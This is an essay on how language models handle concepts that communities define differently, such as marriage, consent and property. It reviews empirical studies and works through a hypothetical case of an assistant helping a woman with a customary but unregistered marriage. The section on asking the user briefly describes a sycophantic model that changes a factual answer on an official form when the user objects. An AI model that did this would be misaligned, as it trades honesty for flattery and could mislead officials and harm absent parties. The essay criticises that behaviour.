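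Such a model resembles the clerk who keeps a complete notebook for each valley and writes the rule about land in both. This wastes space but can protect each notebook's contents. In another experiment, a small model learned facts about invented people from short biographies and could complete 84% of them. When the training data also contained the same facts as questions and answers, that figure fell to 19%, because the two formats had to share the model's limited capacity. Giving each format its own vocabulary raised it to 52%. By analogy, a model that kept the two valleys apart might be less likely to lose one valley's rule about animals. The largest models in this work had about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than leading models, and Howe and Wingate accept that the problem may disappear in larger models.

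Real languages influence one another inside a model. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that differed only in the languages and amounts of text they learned from. Some learned only English, and the others also learned one of eight other languages. The researchers then measured where 1,000 English concepts, including some from family life and law, fell along 50 contrasts such as individual–collective and red–white. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language shifted the English concepts more than changing the random starting point of an English-only model did.

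Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate the idea with a wedding dress, which might be closer to red in one model and to white in another. This is a difference in association, like the disagreements about finches and whales, and it needn't affect which couples either model classifies as married.

Studies of moral values come closer to the content of a concept. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied ten values, such as equality and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used *probes*, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly an idea is present. They trained each probe on abstract descriptions of one value, but the probes also detected the values in stories that didn't name them, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic. When the researchers strengthened the activity a probe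 had picked out, the models judged more events to involve that value and chose more actions that expressed it.

These models therefore seem to connect the general idea of equality with particular cases of it. But another model, GPT-4o, wrote the example sentences and scored every word of the descriptions for relevance, so each probe looked for a single version of each value. If a model also contained a rival community's version of equality, this method couldn't have distinguished the two. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models represent different moral concerns in clearly separate directions, in line with distinctions people draw. This finding also concerns differences between values rather than between versions of the same value.

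A test of how a model represents marriage would need both a congregation's and the state's judgments about which couples are married. Researchers could train one probe on each set of judgments, then check whether the model represents two separate concepts of marriage or one concept with exceptions.

### Whose verdicts do models give by default?

The best evidence on consent is a repeat of one of Sommers's experiments. A customer buys a product to earn reward points towards a trip, and plans to give the product away. In one version the clerk lies about what the product is, and in the other about whether the purchase earns points. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) gave the story to eight models, which answered as 202 invented people. The table compares average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

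| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, when the clerk lies about the product | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent, when the clerk lies about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| How much the lie about the product matters | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| How much the lie about the points matters | 6.31 | 6.41 |

In the models' answers, as in people's, the lie about points mattered more but left more consent intact. Seven of the eight models showed this pattern for consent. Arbel concludes that models have learned how ordinary people reason about consent, even where that reasoning contradicts legal doctrine. But Sommers published her results in 2020, so the models may have learned some of the pattern from her article or discussions of it.

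I would put more weight on the difference in level.

The average person leaned towards saying that the customer who wanted points had consented, while the models leaned clearly against it. Since the facts were fixed, the models seem to apply a stricter conception of consent. Arbel suggests that safety training may have made models cautious about consent, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

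*Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 model configurations to divide 100 points of ownership among the claimants in 42 property disputes written for the study. The models' answers matched people's answers about as closely as people's matched each other's (0.698 and 0.700, where 1 means identical answers). But the models' answers were much more similar to one another (0.829). People's answers fell into distinct groups on 14 of the disputes, and the models' answers did so on only five.

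| Dispute | Points to | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sword forged from someone else's iron | The maker | Two camps, around 14 and 70 | Around 70 |
| A tent that one partner bought and both used | The buyer | Two camps, around 51 and 100 | Around 70 |
| Amber that one person uncovers, a wave carries off and another picks up | The second finder | Around 100 | Two camps, around 40 and 70 |

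The models gave the larger camp's answer about the sword, but their answer about the tent fell between two camps. They were also less sensitive than people to the value of the materials. When the object changed from a rabbit woven from grass to a gold necklace, the maker's share fell by 43 points among people and by 21 among models.

These disputes are good evidence about concepts, but they don't show which country's version of ownership the models follow, because all the participants came from China. Qwen 3.8 Max, a Chinese model, came closest to the participants' answers, but two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, were no closer than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's country of origin may also be a poor guide to its values, since *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

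Comparisons across many countries mostly concern manners. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 situations, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various settings. They asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rate the same situations, both for named societies and with no society named. With no society named, three models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. These ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, however. When they were compared with the answers from each society, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model.

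*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman et al., 2026) found a similar default in three smaller open models. When a question about etiquette named no country, the models' advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. Naming the United States also changed the models' internal activity less than naming any other country did. However, in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answering a values survey as a "typical person" gave answers that resembled those of Catholic Europe. So "Western" describes the default better than "American" does, and which Western culture the answers most resemble depends on the questions.

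### What training does when annotators disagree

A model may default to one version of a concept partly because of how developers combine people's judgments. Suppose ten annotators label couples who had a religious wedding but never registered it. Six follow the state's rule and say "not married", and four follow the congregation's and say "married". What a model can learn depends on which labels the developers keep.

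| What the developers keep | What the model can learn about these couples |
|---|---|
| The majority label | They are not married |
| The share of votes | 40% of annotators call them married |
| Each person's labels, with an identifier | Six people follow one rule and four follow another |

With majority labels, a thousand such couples produce a thousand identical labels, and the congregation's version disappears from the data. Vote shares preserve the disagreement, but they would be the same if all ten annotators were wavering. A model of individual annotators can learn that the same four people say "married" every time, and so keep their version.

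Training on preferences can turn a modest majority among people into near unanimity in a model's answers. In a common method, people choose between two answers, and a scoring model learns to score them so that the difference reflects the votes. A 60–40 split gives a difference of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Further training makes the main model more likely to give the higher-scoring answer, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by e raised to the score difference divided by the penalty's weight. If the two answers start out equally likely and the weight is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model would give the majority's answer about 98% of the time.

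Xiao and colleagues found the kind of uniformity this process would produce, but they compared finished models, so they couldn't isolate the effect of training. They point to newer methods that allow for hidden differences between the people giving feedback, instead of assuming they all share one preference.

Such methods need several judgments from each person, which many datasets don't have. They also can't preserve a version that none of the annotators holds. When a stranger asks whether a couple are married, a model that can predict all ten annotators' answers still has to give one of them.

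### Can models switch to a named community's version?

Models' advice fits a country's norms more often when the prompt names the country, and much more often when it states the relevant rule. Arif and colleagues wrote 9,261 scenarios from published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the profile, the host should put it aside to open later. The table shows how often the models' freely written advice fitted the profiles.

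| What the prompt included | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cultural information | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| The country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| The country and its norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| The country and the opposite norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The last row shows that the models mostly followed whatever norm the prompt stated, true or false. They still kept their knowledge of the country. When the researchers stopped Llama and Gemma from drawing on the stated norm while answering, the models did about as well as when the prompt stated no norm. Further training on examples with false norms raised the figures in the last row to between 85% and 93%.

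That remedy is risky for plural concepts because the benchmark gives each country one correct norm, while a statement that contradicts a national profile may be true of a community within that country. In *Tsambo*, for example, the two sides disagreed about whether custom required a formal handover of the bride. A model that had learned to discount anything contrary to its profile of South African custom might reject a user's accurate account of how her own community marries.

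When models have to estimate a society's norms themselves, they make societies look too similar. Eriksson and colleagues also had the four models estimate the average rating in each of the 90 societies, and the estimated differences between societies were less than half the size of the real ones. For a typical situation, the estimates were also only weakly related to which societies were actually stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about what they find vulgar.

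Asking in the local language brought modest improvements. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but no model reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) likewise found that models' judgments of a moral dilemma vary with the language it is written in, but only sporadically match the values of that language's speakers. An answer in Arabic is therefore weak evidence that the model has adopted an Arab community's version of a concept.

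Models also make the members of a community too alike, which is closer to stereotyping. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compared the spread of answers among simulated and real people. The simulations kept 70% to 87% of the real spread for Western, industrialised countries, but 11% to 60% for other countries. In models with 70 billion parameters, training to align them with human preferences widened this gap. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found a similar pattern for gender. When models described themselves as nonbinary people, their descriptions were less varied and used more words that marked out the group than when they did so as men.

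Too little variety in a model's answers about marriage would hide disputes within a community. South African Muslims, for example, have argued both for and against state recognition of their marriages. If a model answers as "a South African Muslim" a hundred times and gives nearly the same answer each time, its answers don't reflect that disagreement, even if the average answer is accurate.

Most of these results are about norms and attitudes rather than concepts. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) tested culturally specific kinship terms, some of which depend on who is married to whom, and found that models recognise terms they fail to produce in their own writing. Arif and colleagues saw the same gap with etiquette. Given only the country, models picked the right behaviour from two options 76% to 87% of the time, well above their scores when giving advice in their own words. So a multiple-choice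 test could overstate how well a model would apply a community's version of marriage when drafting a letter for a widow.

Arbel ran the consent experiment both with and without detailed personas. The personas brought models' ratings of how much a lie mattered closer to people's, but the models' ratings of consent remained low. This is only indirect evidence about whether models switch between versions of consent, because the personas didn't represent communities with known rules.

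### Do models narrow or shift people's own concepts?

Experiments have found that models make people's writing more alike. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from a model, but that the stories also resembled each other more. People who used ChatGPT to generate ideas also produced ideas that were harder to tell apart. Two people can write similar stories about a wedding and still disagree about who is married, so this narrowing of expression and ideas may or may not extend to concepts.

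The larger worry is a loop in which models learn from people, people adopt what models write, and later models learn from the result. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after OpenAI released new GPT versions, as one would expect from such a loop. But the drops could also occur because a new release attracts different users or changes what people use the model for, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has established the mechanism.

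*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models the loop mathematically and treats as important both whether everyone shares one model and whether people's writing feeds back into it. In a simple version, community A's usage of a word starts at 0 and community B's at 1. Both use a model that reflects the average of its data, and in each round both move a tenth of the way towards it. After ten rounds, the gap between them has shrunk to 35% of its original size. If A supplies 80% of the data, the average stays at 0.2 however often the developers retrain the model, so B moves four times as far as A. If each community had its own model, neither would move.

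This calculation assumes that people move towards the model, and nobody has measured whether they do for consent, property or marriage. Researchers could test this directly by having people use a model for several weeks and then judge cases like those of Sommers or of Xiao and colleagues, alongside a control group that didn't use it.

In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (March 2026), Goyal, Pal and colleagues compared how AI agents use concepts among themselves on Moltbook with how humans use them on Reddit. Moltbook is a copy of the discussion site Reddit, but its posts come from AI agents that people have set up. The researchers matched five communities on the two sites and chose 15 concepts for each, such as grief and relationship for a community where members share personal troubles. They converted each use of a concept into a list of numbers representing its context, then measured the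 distance between the average agent use and the average human use.

| Community | Distance between agents and people |
|---|---|
| Personal troubles | 0.345 |
| Philosophy | 0.236 |
| Technology | 0.169 |
| Consciousness | 0.077 |
| Trading | 0.076 |

Agents and people wrote about trading in similar contexts, but about grief and relationships in quite different ones. Agents also used the concepts in the personal community more uniformly than people did. Style may explain part of the difference in contexts, since agents wrote more formally and said "I" far less often, but it can't easily explain why the difference was so small for consciousness. Someone who writes about relationships in an unusual context may still have an ordinary concept of a relationship, and the study didn't collect judgments about particular cases.

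Goyal and colleagues' study did not measure any effect on human readers, but it suggests one way communities can come to sound alike. A program could identify which of the five communities a post came from, using only its text, 60% of the time on Moltbook and 74% on Reddit. A third of Moltbook's agents posted in more than one community, compared with 0.5% of Reddit's users. When the researchers kept only authors who posted in a single community, Moltbook's figure rose to 80%, above Reddit's. The agents' communities had seemed alike mainly because the same authors were writing in several of them. A popular model that drafts wedding contracts and answers inheritance questions in both valleys would likewise be one author writing in more than one community.

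## Which community's version should an AI follow?

The designers of a model that serves many communities can choose which version of marriage it uses, or leave the choice to its training. Suppose Mara and Jonas marry by the custom of their community. Their families agree on gifts, an elder blesses them, and two hundred people come to the feast. In their country only registration gives a marriage legal effect, and they never register theirs. First Jonas and later Mara turn to an AI assistant for help, three times in all:

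- Jonas wants a speech for the feast that welcomes Mara as his wife.
- After an accident leaves Jonas unconscious, a hospital form asks Mara who his next of kin is. By law a registered spouse may decide on his treatment, and if there isn't one, his brother Peter may.
- Nine years after the wedding, Jonas dies without a will, and the form for his estate asks Mara whether she is his surviving spouse. If she isn't, his house goes to Peter.

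### The user's community

Anyone at the feast would call Mara the wife of Jonas. An assistant that wrote "partner" instead, or added that the marriage has no legal effect, would insult the couple and help nobody. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats a community's sense of what is appropriate as one of its ways of preventing conflict among people who don't share values. People learn it from each other's approval and disapproval, and it varies with the situation. A chatbot often lacks information about who is using it and why, so its designers make it bland enough for any setting. Leibo and colleagues would prefer many assistants, with communities able to set the norms for their own.

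Researchers call the attempt to serve people with different values and concepts *pluralistic alignment*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of it. A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a specified perspective. An *Overton* model, named after the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable, presents every reasonable answer. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Following Mara's community is a case of steering. Its great merit is that people who reject a model's default version of marriage can still use the model.

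If the assistant were steered towards custom, it would also name Mara as Jonas's next of kin and surviving spouse. That answer could be a false statement to an official if she gave it on the estate form. Peter might ask the same assistant for help. If his church counts only registered marriages, the assistant would help Mara claim the house as Jonas's widow and help Peter claim it by arguing that Jonas left no widow.

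Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give a partial answer in *Societal and technological progress*. Under what they call *polycentric governance*, communities may customise their assistants only within the constraints of the wider society, and overlapping authorities, including users, app developers and regulators, share control of how an assistant behaves. This could stop the assistant from applying custom to the estate form, but only if another rule specifies where the community's authority ends.

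It may not be obvious which community is Mara's, and one approach is to learn the groups from data. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) developed an algorithm that uses people's comparisons of courses of action to group members of a society with similar priorities, and learns how to act for each group. They tested it on simulated people. Fifteen firefighters had five different ways of weighing good professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The algorithm found four or five groups, which matched about 97% of the firefighters' preferences. In a driving simulation with 14 sets of priorities, four to six groups matched about 91%.

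The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. Mara's relatives and Peter's church may value marriage equally and still disagree about whether she is married, so the assumption fails in this case. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future work let a value mean different things to different people.

Following a community's version also requires deciding who speaks for the community. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin warned in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that a group's leaders are often its older men, and she argued that younger women must take part when a state negotiates the group's rights. An assistant that learns a custom from elders, or from whoever writes most about it, also gets only some members' version. Those members might hold, as Matthew Hale did, that a bride consents once and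 for all, and Jonas might want his speech to thank Mara for a promise she can never take back. Or they might accept the marriage even if Mara is fifteen. The satire *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) mocks designers who would defer to a community in such cases. Its narrator insists that AI for the police must reflect police values, "whatever they may be".

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar described how a state that gives a minority more control over family law can expose women in that minority to mistreatment. She didn't want these women to have to choose between their culture and their rights, so she proposed dividing authority over family law. A religious community might decide who is married while the state decides how to divide the property, and people could turn to one authority when the other failed them. Many wives would be safer under that division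 than under either authority alone, but it wouldn't help Mara, because her state protects only the spouses it has registered.

### The law of the place

The best argument for following local law on the estate form is that one court can bind both Mara and Peter, even though they never accepted each other's rules about marriage. Both can look up the rule, and switching to a different assistant won't change it. The assistant would advise Mara to answer "no" and look for other claims, such as a share of the house if she helped to pay for it. At the hospital, it would name Peter as the person who may decide on treatment. The law doesn't help with the speech, because no statute covers what Jonas should call Mara at a party.

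*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) gives law a similar place. It argues that some values produce failed states and extreme inequality, so developers should train AI to be competent and to meet a fixed floor of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, rather than to share whatever values people happen to have. Pluralism then applies to language, conventions, defaults and the many legitimate trade-offs that respect the floor. On this view, Jonas gets the speech he wants, but the estate form has to be true. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, also rank universal human values above national and industry values, which in turn constrain organisational ones.

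*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* considers the objection that the floor reflects a particular culture. Lawfulness is the part of the floor most open to this objection. In Bali a judge can make an exception that lets a 16-year-old girl marry, so the law and her community may both accept a wedding that United Nations committees call forced. For generations, English textbooks repeated Hale's rule exempting husbands from the charge of raping their wives. But an assistant can report a law without adopting its concepts. In 1980 an honest assistant would have told an English wife that the law probably gave her husband this exemption, but it needn't have told her that she had consented.

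### An aggregate of everyone affected

The assistant could combine the views of everyone the answer affects instead of adopting one side's version. *Social choice theory* is the study of ways to do this. Leibo and colleagues describe two experiments in which AI systems combined people's views. In one, players of a small economic game voted on ways to redistribute money, and a system trained to predict their votes found a policy that won a majority among new players. In the other, a language model drafted a statement of a group's position from its members' opinions, then revised it in response to their criticisms. A mediator like that might help Mara and Peter agree about the house, which would be better for both than a lawsuit.

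Voting works less well when the questions are linked. Suppose the people affected fall into three equal camps, and Mara can inherit only as a spouse.

| | Is Mara Jonas's spouse? | Does a spouse inherit the house? | Does Mara inherit the house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her friends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jonas's elders | Yes | No, it stays in his family | No |
| Peter's church | No, they never registered | Yes | No |
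| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority holds that Mara is a spouse, that spouses inherit the house, and that she doesn't inherit it. These views are inconsistent, and no camp holds all three. Social choice theorists call this problem the *discursive dilemma*. The assistant could avoid the contradiction in two ways, and whoever chooses between them decides who gets the house. If the assistant counts votes only on whether Mara inherits, she loses. If it counts votes on the other two questions and works out what follows, she wins.

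A distributional model avoids the dilemma by reproducing the range of answers people give. Since two camps in three consider Mara a spouse, it would tick "yes" about two times in three. That is useful for simulating a survey but absurd for filling in a form. Sorensen and colleagues also note that such a model gives common opinions more often even when they are harmful, and that somebody has to choose the population it represents. Choosing the wedding guests would put "wife" in the speech, while choosing the whole country could mean that a small community loses its own word for its weddings. At the hospital, the person with the most at stake is unconscious and can't give a view.

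*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that training on average preferences smooths away legitimate differences between groups, but accepts that designers could aggregate preferences in ways that keep minority views visible. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that this isn't enough if participants have no say over the categories. In one project he discusses, residents proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as safety and comfort, and participants then compared pairs of images 37,710 times. Majority voting turned their judgments into training targets for an image model. People preferred the new model's images to the old one's more often than the reverse, but they often had no preference, perhaps because an image can't show whether a street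 is safe for everyone.

Mushkani uses the term *ontological flattening* for cases where designers turn a contested concept into a fixed category, lose the disagreement, and leave the people affected no way to challenge the category. A poll that asks "Are Mara and Jonas married, yes or no?" flattens marriage through its wording.

### What people would accept after reflection

People's present views may rest on mistakes. The Wisconsin judges of 1906 believed that a determined woman could nearly always fight off an attacker, and an assistant should not average that belief into its idea of consent. Leibo and colleagues quote a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *coherent extrapolated volition*, that is meant to remove such errors. Under it, an AI would act on what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together, and were more like the people we want to be.

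Reflection might settle much of the disagreement between Mara and Peter. If Peter knew how Jonas had talked about Mara, he might agree that she should speak for Jonas at the hospital. He would probably not mind the speech. He might also come to think that nine years of shared life entitle her to something. But he might be well informed, have thought about it for years, and still believe that a family's house should stay in the family.

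Leibo and colleagues expect many disputes to end like that. They doubt what they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, the assumption that people reasoning under ideal conditions would come to agree. They point out that some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. They also worry that treating a disagreement as an error makes it easier to dismiss the people who lose. A defender can reply that the volition has to be *coherent*, so the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. That makes the proposal safer, but it leaves the AI with no instruction about the house, even though Mara's form is due on Friday.

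There is also a practical difficulty, because no one can give Peter another fifty years to think. An assistant would have to predict where his reflection would lead, and neither he nor Mara could check whether the prediction was just the assistant's own opinion.

### The best-justified version

Someone who follows Haslanger's method of amelioration would ask what marriage is for and choose the meaning of the word that best serves that purpose. If marriage exists to protect people who have built their lives around each other, Mara qualifies as fully as any registered wife. The assistant would then call her a wife in the speech, next of kin at the hospital and a surviving spouse on the form.

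This rule gives the same three answers as Mara's community, but for a reason Peter might accept even though he doesn't follow her customs. We can also use it to correct a community. A version of marriage that includes fifteen-year-olds, or that takes away a wife's right to refuse, serves no purpose we should want to protect.

It is still poor advice about the form, because the official who reads the form will apply the statute as it stands. A better concept of marriage is a reason to change the statute, and the assistant could help Mara write to her representative about that. People also disagree about the purpose, as they did in *Obergefell*, so the assistant's developer would have to pick one. OpenAI declines that role in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company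 would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Haslanger thought that philosophers' proposals do little to change what words mean. A developer whose assistant drafts letters and forms in thousands of communities would have far more influence, and few of those communities would be able to object.

### Showing several versions, or asking

When people reasonably disagree, an Overton model presents the different views. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), some researchers think ordinary training already encourages this, since longer answers tend to include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to do this directly. An earlier method needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their answers.

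This approach works well for the estate form, because the assistant can explain that Mara is Jonas's widow by custom but not in law, and that the form concerns her legal status. It works badly for the speech, where a survey of views about marriage would be out of place. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of public support or filtering answers top-down. The assistant might present Hale's view of wives as one option among several if the threshold is low, and might leave out Mara's custom if it is high.

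The assistant could instead ask Mara what she means. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) give the example of someone who asks an AI system to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The person imagines bold shapes and very little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. Correcting the poster repeatedly is slow, so Subramonyam et al. propose that the system list how it has interpreted the request (colour, lettering, imagery) and let the person add "less text". In Mara's case, the assistant might say that it takes "spouse" to mean a registered spouse because the form comes from a state office, and ask whether she has reason to think otherwise.

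That gives her something to correct, though Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that the displayed interpretation faithfully shows what is going on inside the model. Correct answers don't show this either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one area of organisational decision-making, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of deciding. To find out whether an assistant is applying the registry's version or the elders', one has to ask it about couples on whom the two disagree.

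Asking the user can also lead an assistant to give in to her. If Mara replies "But I *am* his wife", a sycophantic model may change its answer about the form. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism depends on how a system behaves during a disagreement, not on how wide a range of answers it can produce. The system should be able to hold its position under pressure, and when it changes its answer, the user should be able to tell whether it had a reason. Here the assistant can agree that everyone at the feast regards Mara as Jonas's wife and still say that the form asks about something else.

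A more serious limit is that the assistant can ask questions only of the person using it. Jonas is unconscious and then dies, and Peter isn't in the conversation. Mara can say which version of marriage she prefers, but she can't accept its consequences on Peter's behalf.

### The version that the purpose calls for

English judges in the 1940s held that an Indian marriage prevented a second wedding but didn't entitle the spouses to an English divorce. An assistant could likewise decide what "married" means based on the purpose of each request. It would follow custom for a speech celebrating a wedding that the guests have just attended. For an estate form, it would use the statute that an official will apply to the answers.

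The hospital form has two purposes. Doctors want to know whom to call and who can tell them what Jonas would have wanted, and Mara is the obvious person for that. They also need to know who may legally decide on his treatment, and that is Peter. Under most of the other rules, the assistant would look for one person to name. If it considers what the form is for, it can suggest that Mara list herself as Jonas's partner and main contact, add that their marriage is unregistered, and provide Peter's number.

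The *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, leans towards this rule. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. One of the five values, "care", includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

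OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, endorsed "intellectual freedom" on contested subjects, the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Under OpenAI's *chain of command*, the company sets limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. A developer could therefore build one assistant for the estates office that uses the statutory definition of a spouse, and another for Mara's community that follows custom.

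The five values don't all support the same answer on Mara's form. Faithfulness to her intent might support "yes", honesty supports "no", and care for those affected has to include Peter. The phrase "relevant social norms" doesn't settle whose norms are relevant when her relatives and the registry disagree. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made a related criticism of the new Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a generally favourable review. He complained that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show a model what to do in a difficult case.

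The rule has two weaknesses. First, people can disagree about what a form is for. If inheritance law exists to protect those who depended on the dead, Mara has a good claim to be someone it was written for. Second, the institution that writes the form usually defines its purpose, so an assistant that always accepts that purpose will side with the registry in every disagreement with a community.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake?

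| Rule | Call Mara a wife in the speech? | Name her as next of kin? | Call her the surviving spouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's community | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Law of the place | No view | No, Peter decides | No |
| Aggregate | Yes, if the guests vote | Depends who votes | Depends what they vote on |
| Reflection | Yes | Probably | Perhaps no answer |
| Best-justified version | Yes | Yes, if marriage protects people who depend on each other | Yes, on the same condition |
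| Showing or asking | As Jonas prefers | Explain both, but Jonas can't reply | Explain both, but Peter is absent |
| Purpose | Yes | Yes as contact, with Peter to decide | No |

Every rule at least permits "wife" in the speech. The rules differ at the hospital, and most of all on the estate form, where Peter would lose a house if there were a mistake. If Jonas dislikes a word in the speech, he can cross it out before the feast. Nobody can reverse an operation, and a court might take two years to reverse a mistake about the house.

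This suggests treating the requests differently. When the user will bear the consequences and can undo them, the assistant has little reason to resist the version the user's community holds. When an act binds someone outside the conversation, a better default is the version used by the institution whose decision will bind everyone concerned. The assistant should say that it is using that version and help the user challenge it. It should be even more careful if it can submit the form itself, because Mara would then have no chance to notice the answer before an official does.

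The same test explains why some speeches aren't harmless. If Mara is fifteen, or if the speech declares that she can never refuse her husband, Jonas is asking for something that Mara will have to live with. The test also applies to consent more generally. When Frank, who lied about being married, asks an assistant whether Ellen consented to sleep with him, Ellen isn't there to answer.

On many forms, the assistant can also avoid choosing a version. Mara could write, "We married by custom nine years ago, before our families, and did not register the marriage." The elder and the clerk would both accept that as true, and each could apply their own rule to it. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that alignment should aim to make people's different models of the world usable by one another, without requiring them to agree. A plain description of the facts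 does that well, but it won't fit in a box marked "yes" or "no", and it won't get Mara the house if the statute is against her. The assistant could have helped her more at the time of the wedding by mentioning, separately from the speech, that she and Jonas might want to register or make wills.

Any fixed default may slow later change. On Haslanger's account, friends called same-sex couples married before the law recognised their marriages. If assistants had quietly corrected the word in every letter and form, officials would have received fewer claims from such couples and felt less pressure to change the law. Even with a default that favours the community, an assistant that has learned a custom from textbooks may keep repeating it to people who have already given it up. The official version of customary law in South Africa likewise retained customs that people had already abandoned.

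Leibo and colleagues want assistants to keep learning from the approval and disapproval of the people around them. That would help with the speech, where the guests can react, but Peter never sees the conversation about the form, so he can't react to it. Mushkani accepts a simplified category if its scope is limited, the reason for it is documented, known alternatives and dissent are recorded, and the people affected have a way to revise it or appeal. By that standard, an estates office could keep using the statutory definition if its form had a line for marriages the statute doesn't cover. Without that line, the office's files would list Mara only as someone who wasn't a spouse, and a legislator couldn't use them to count the widows the law leaves out.
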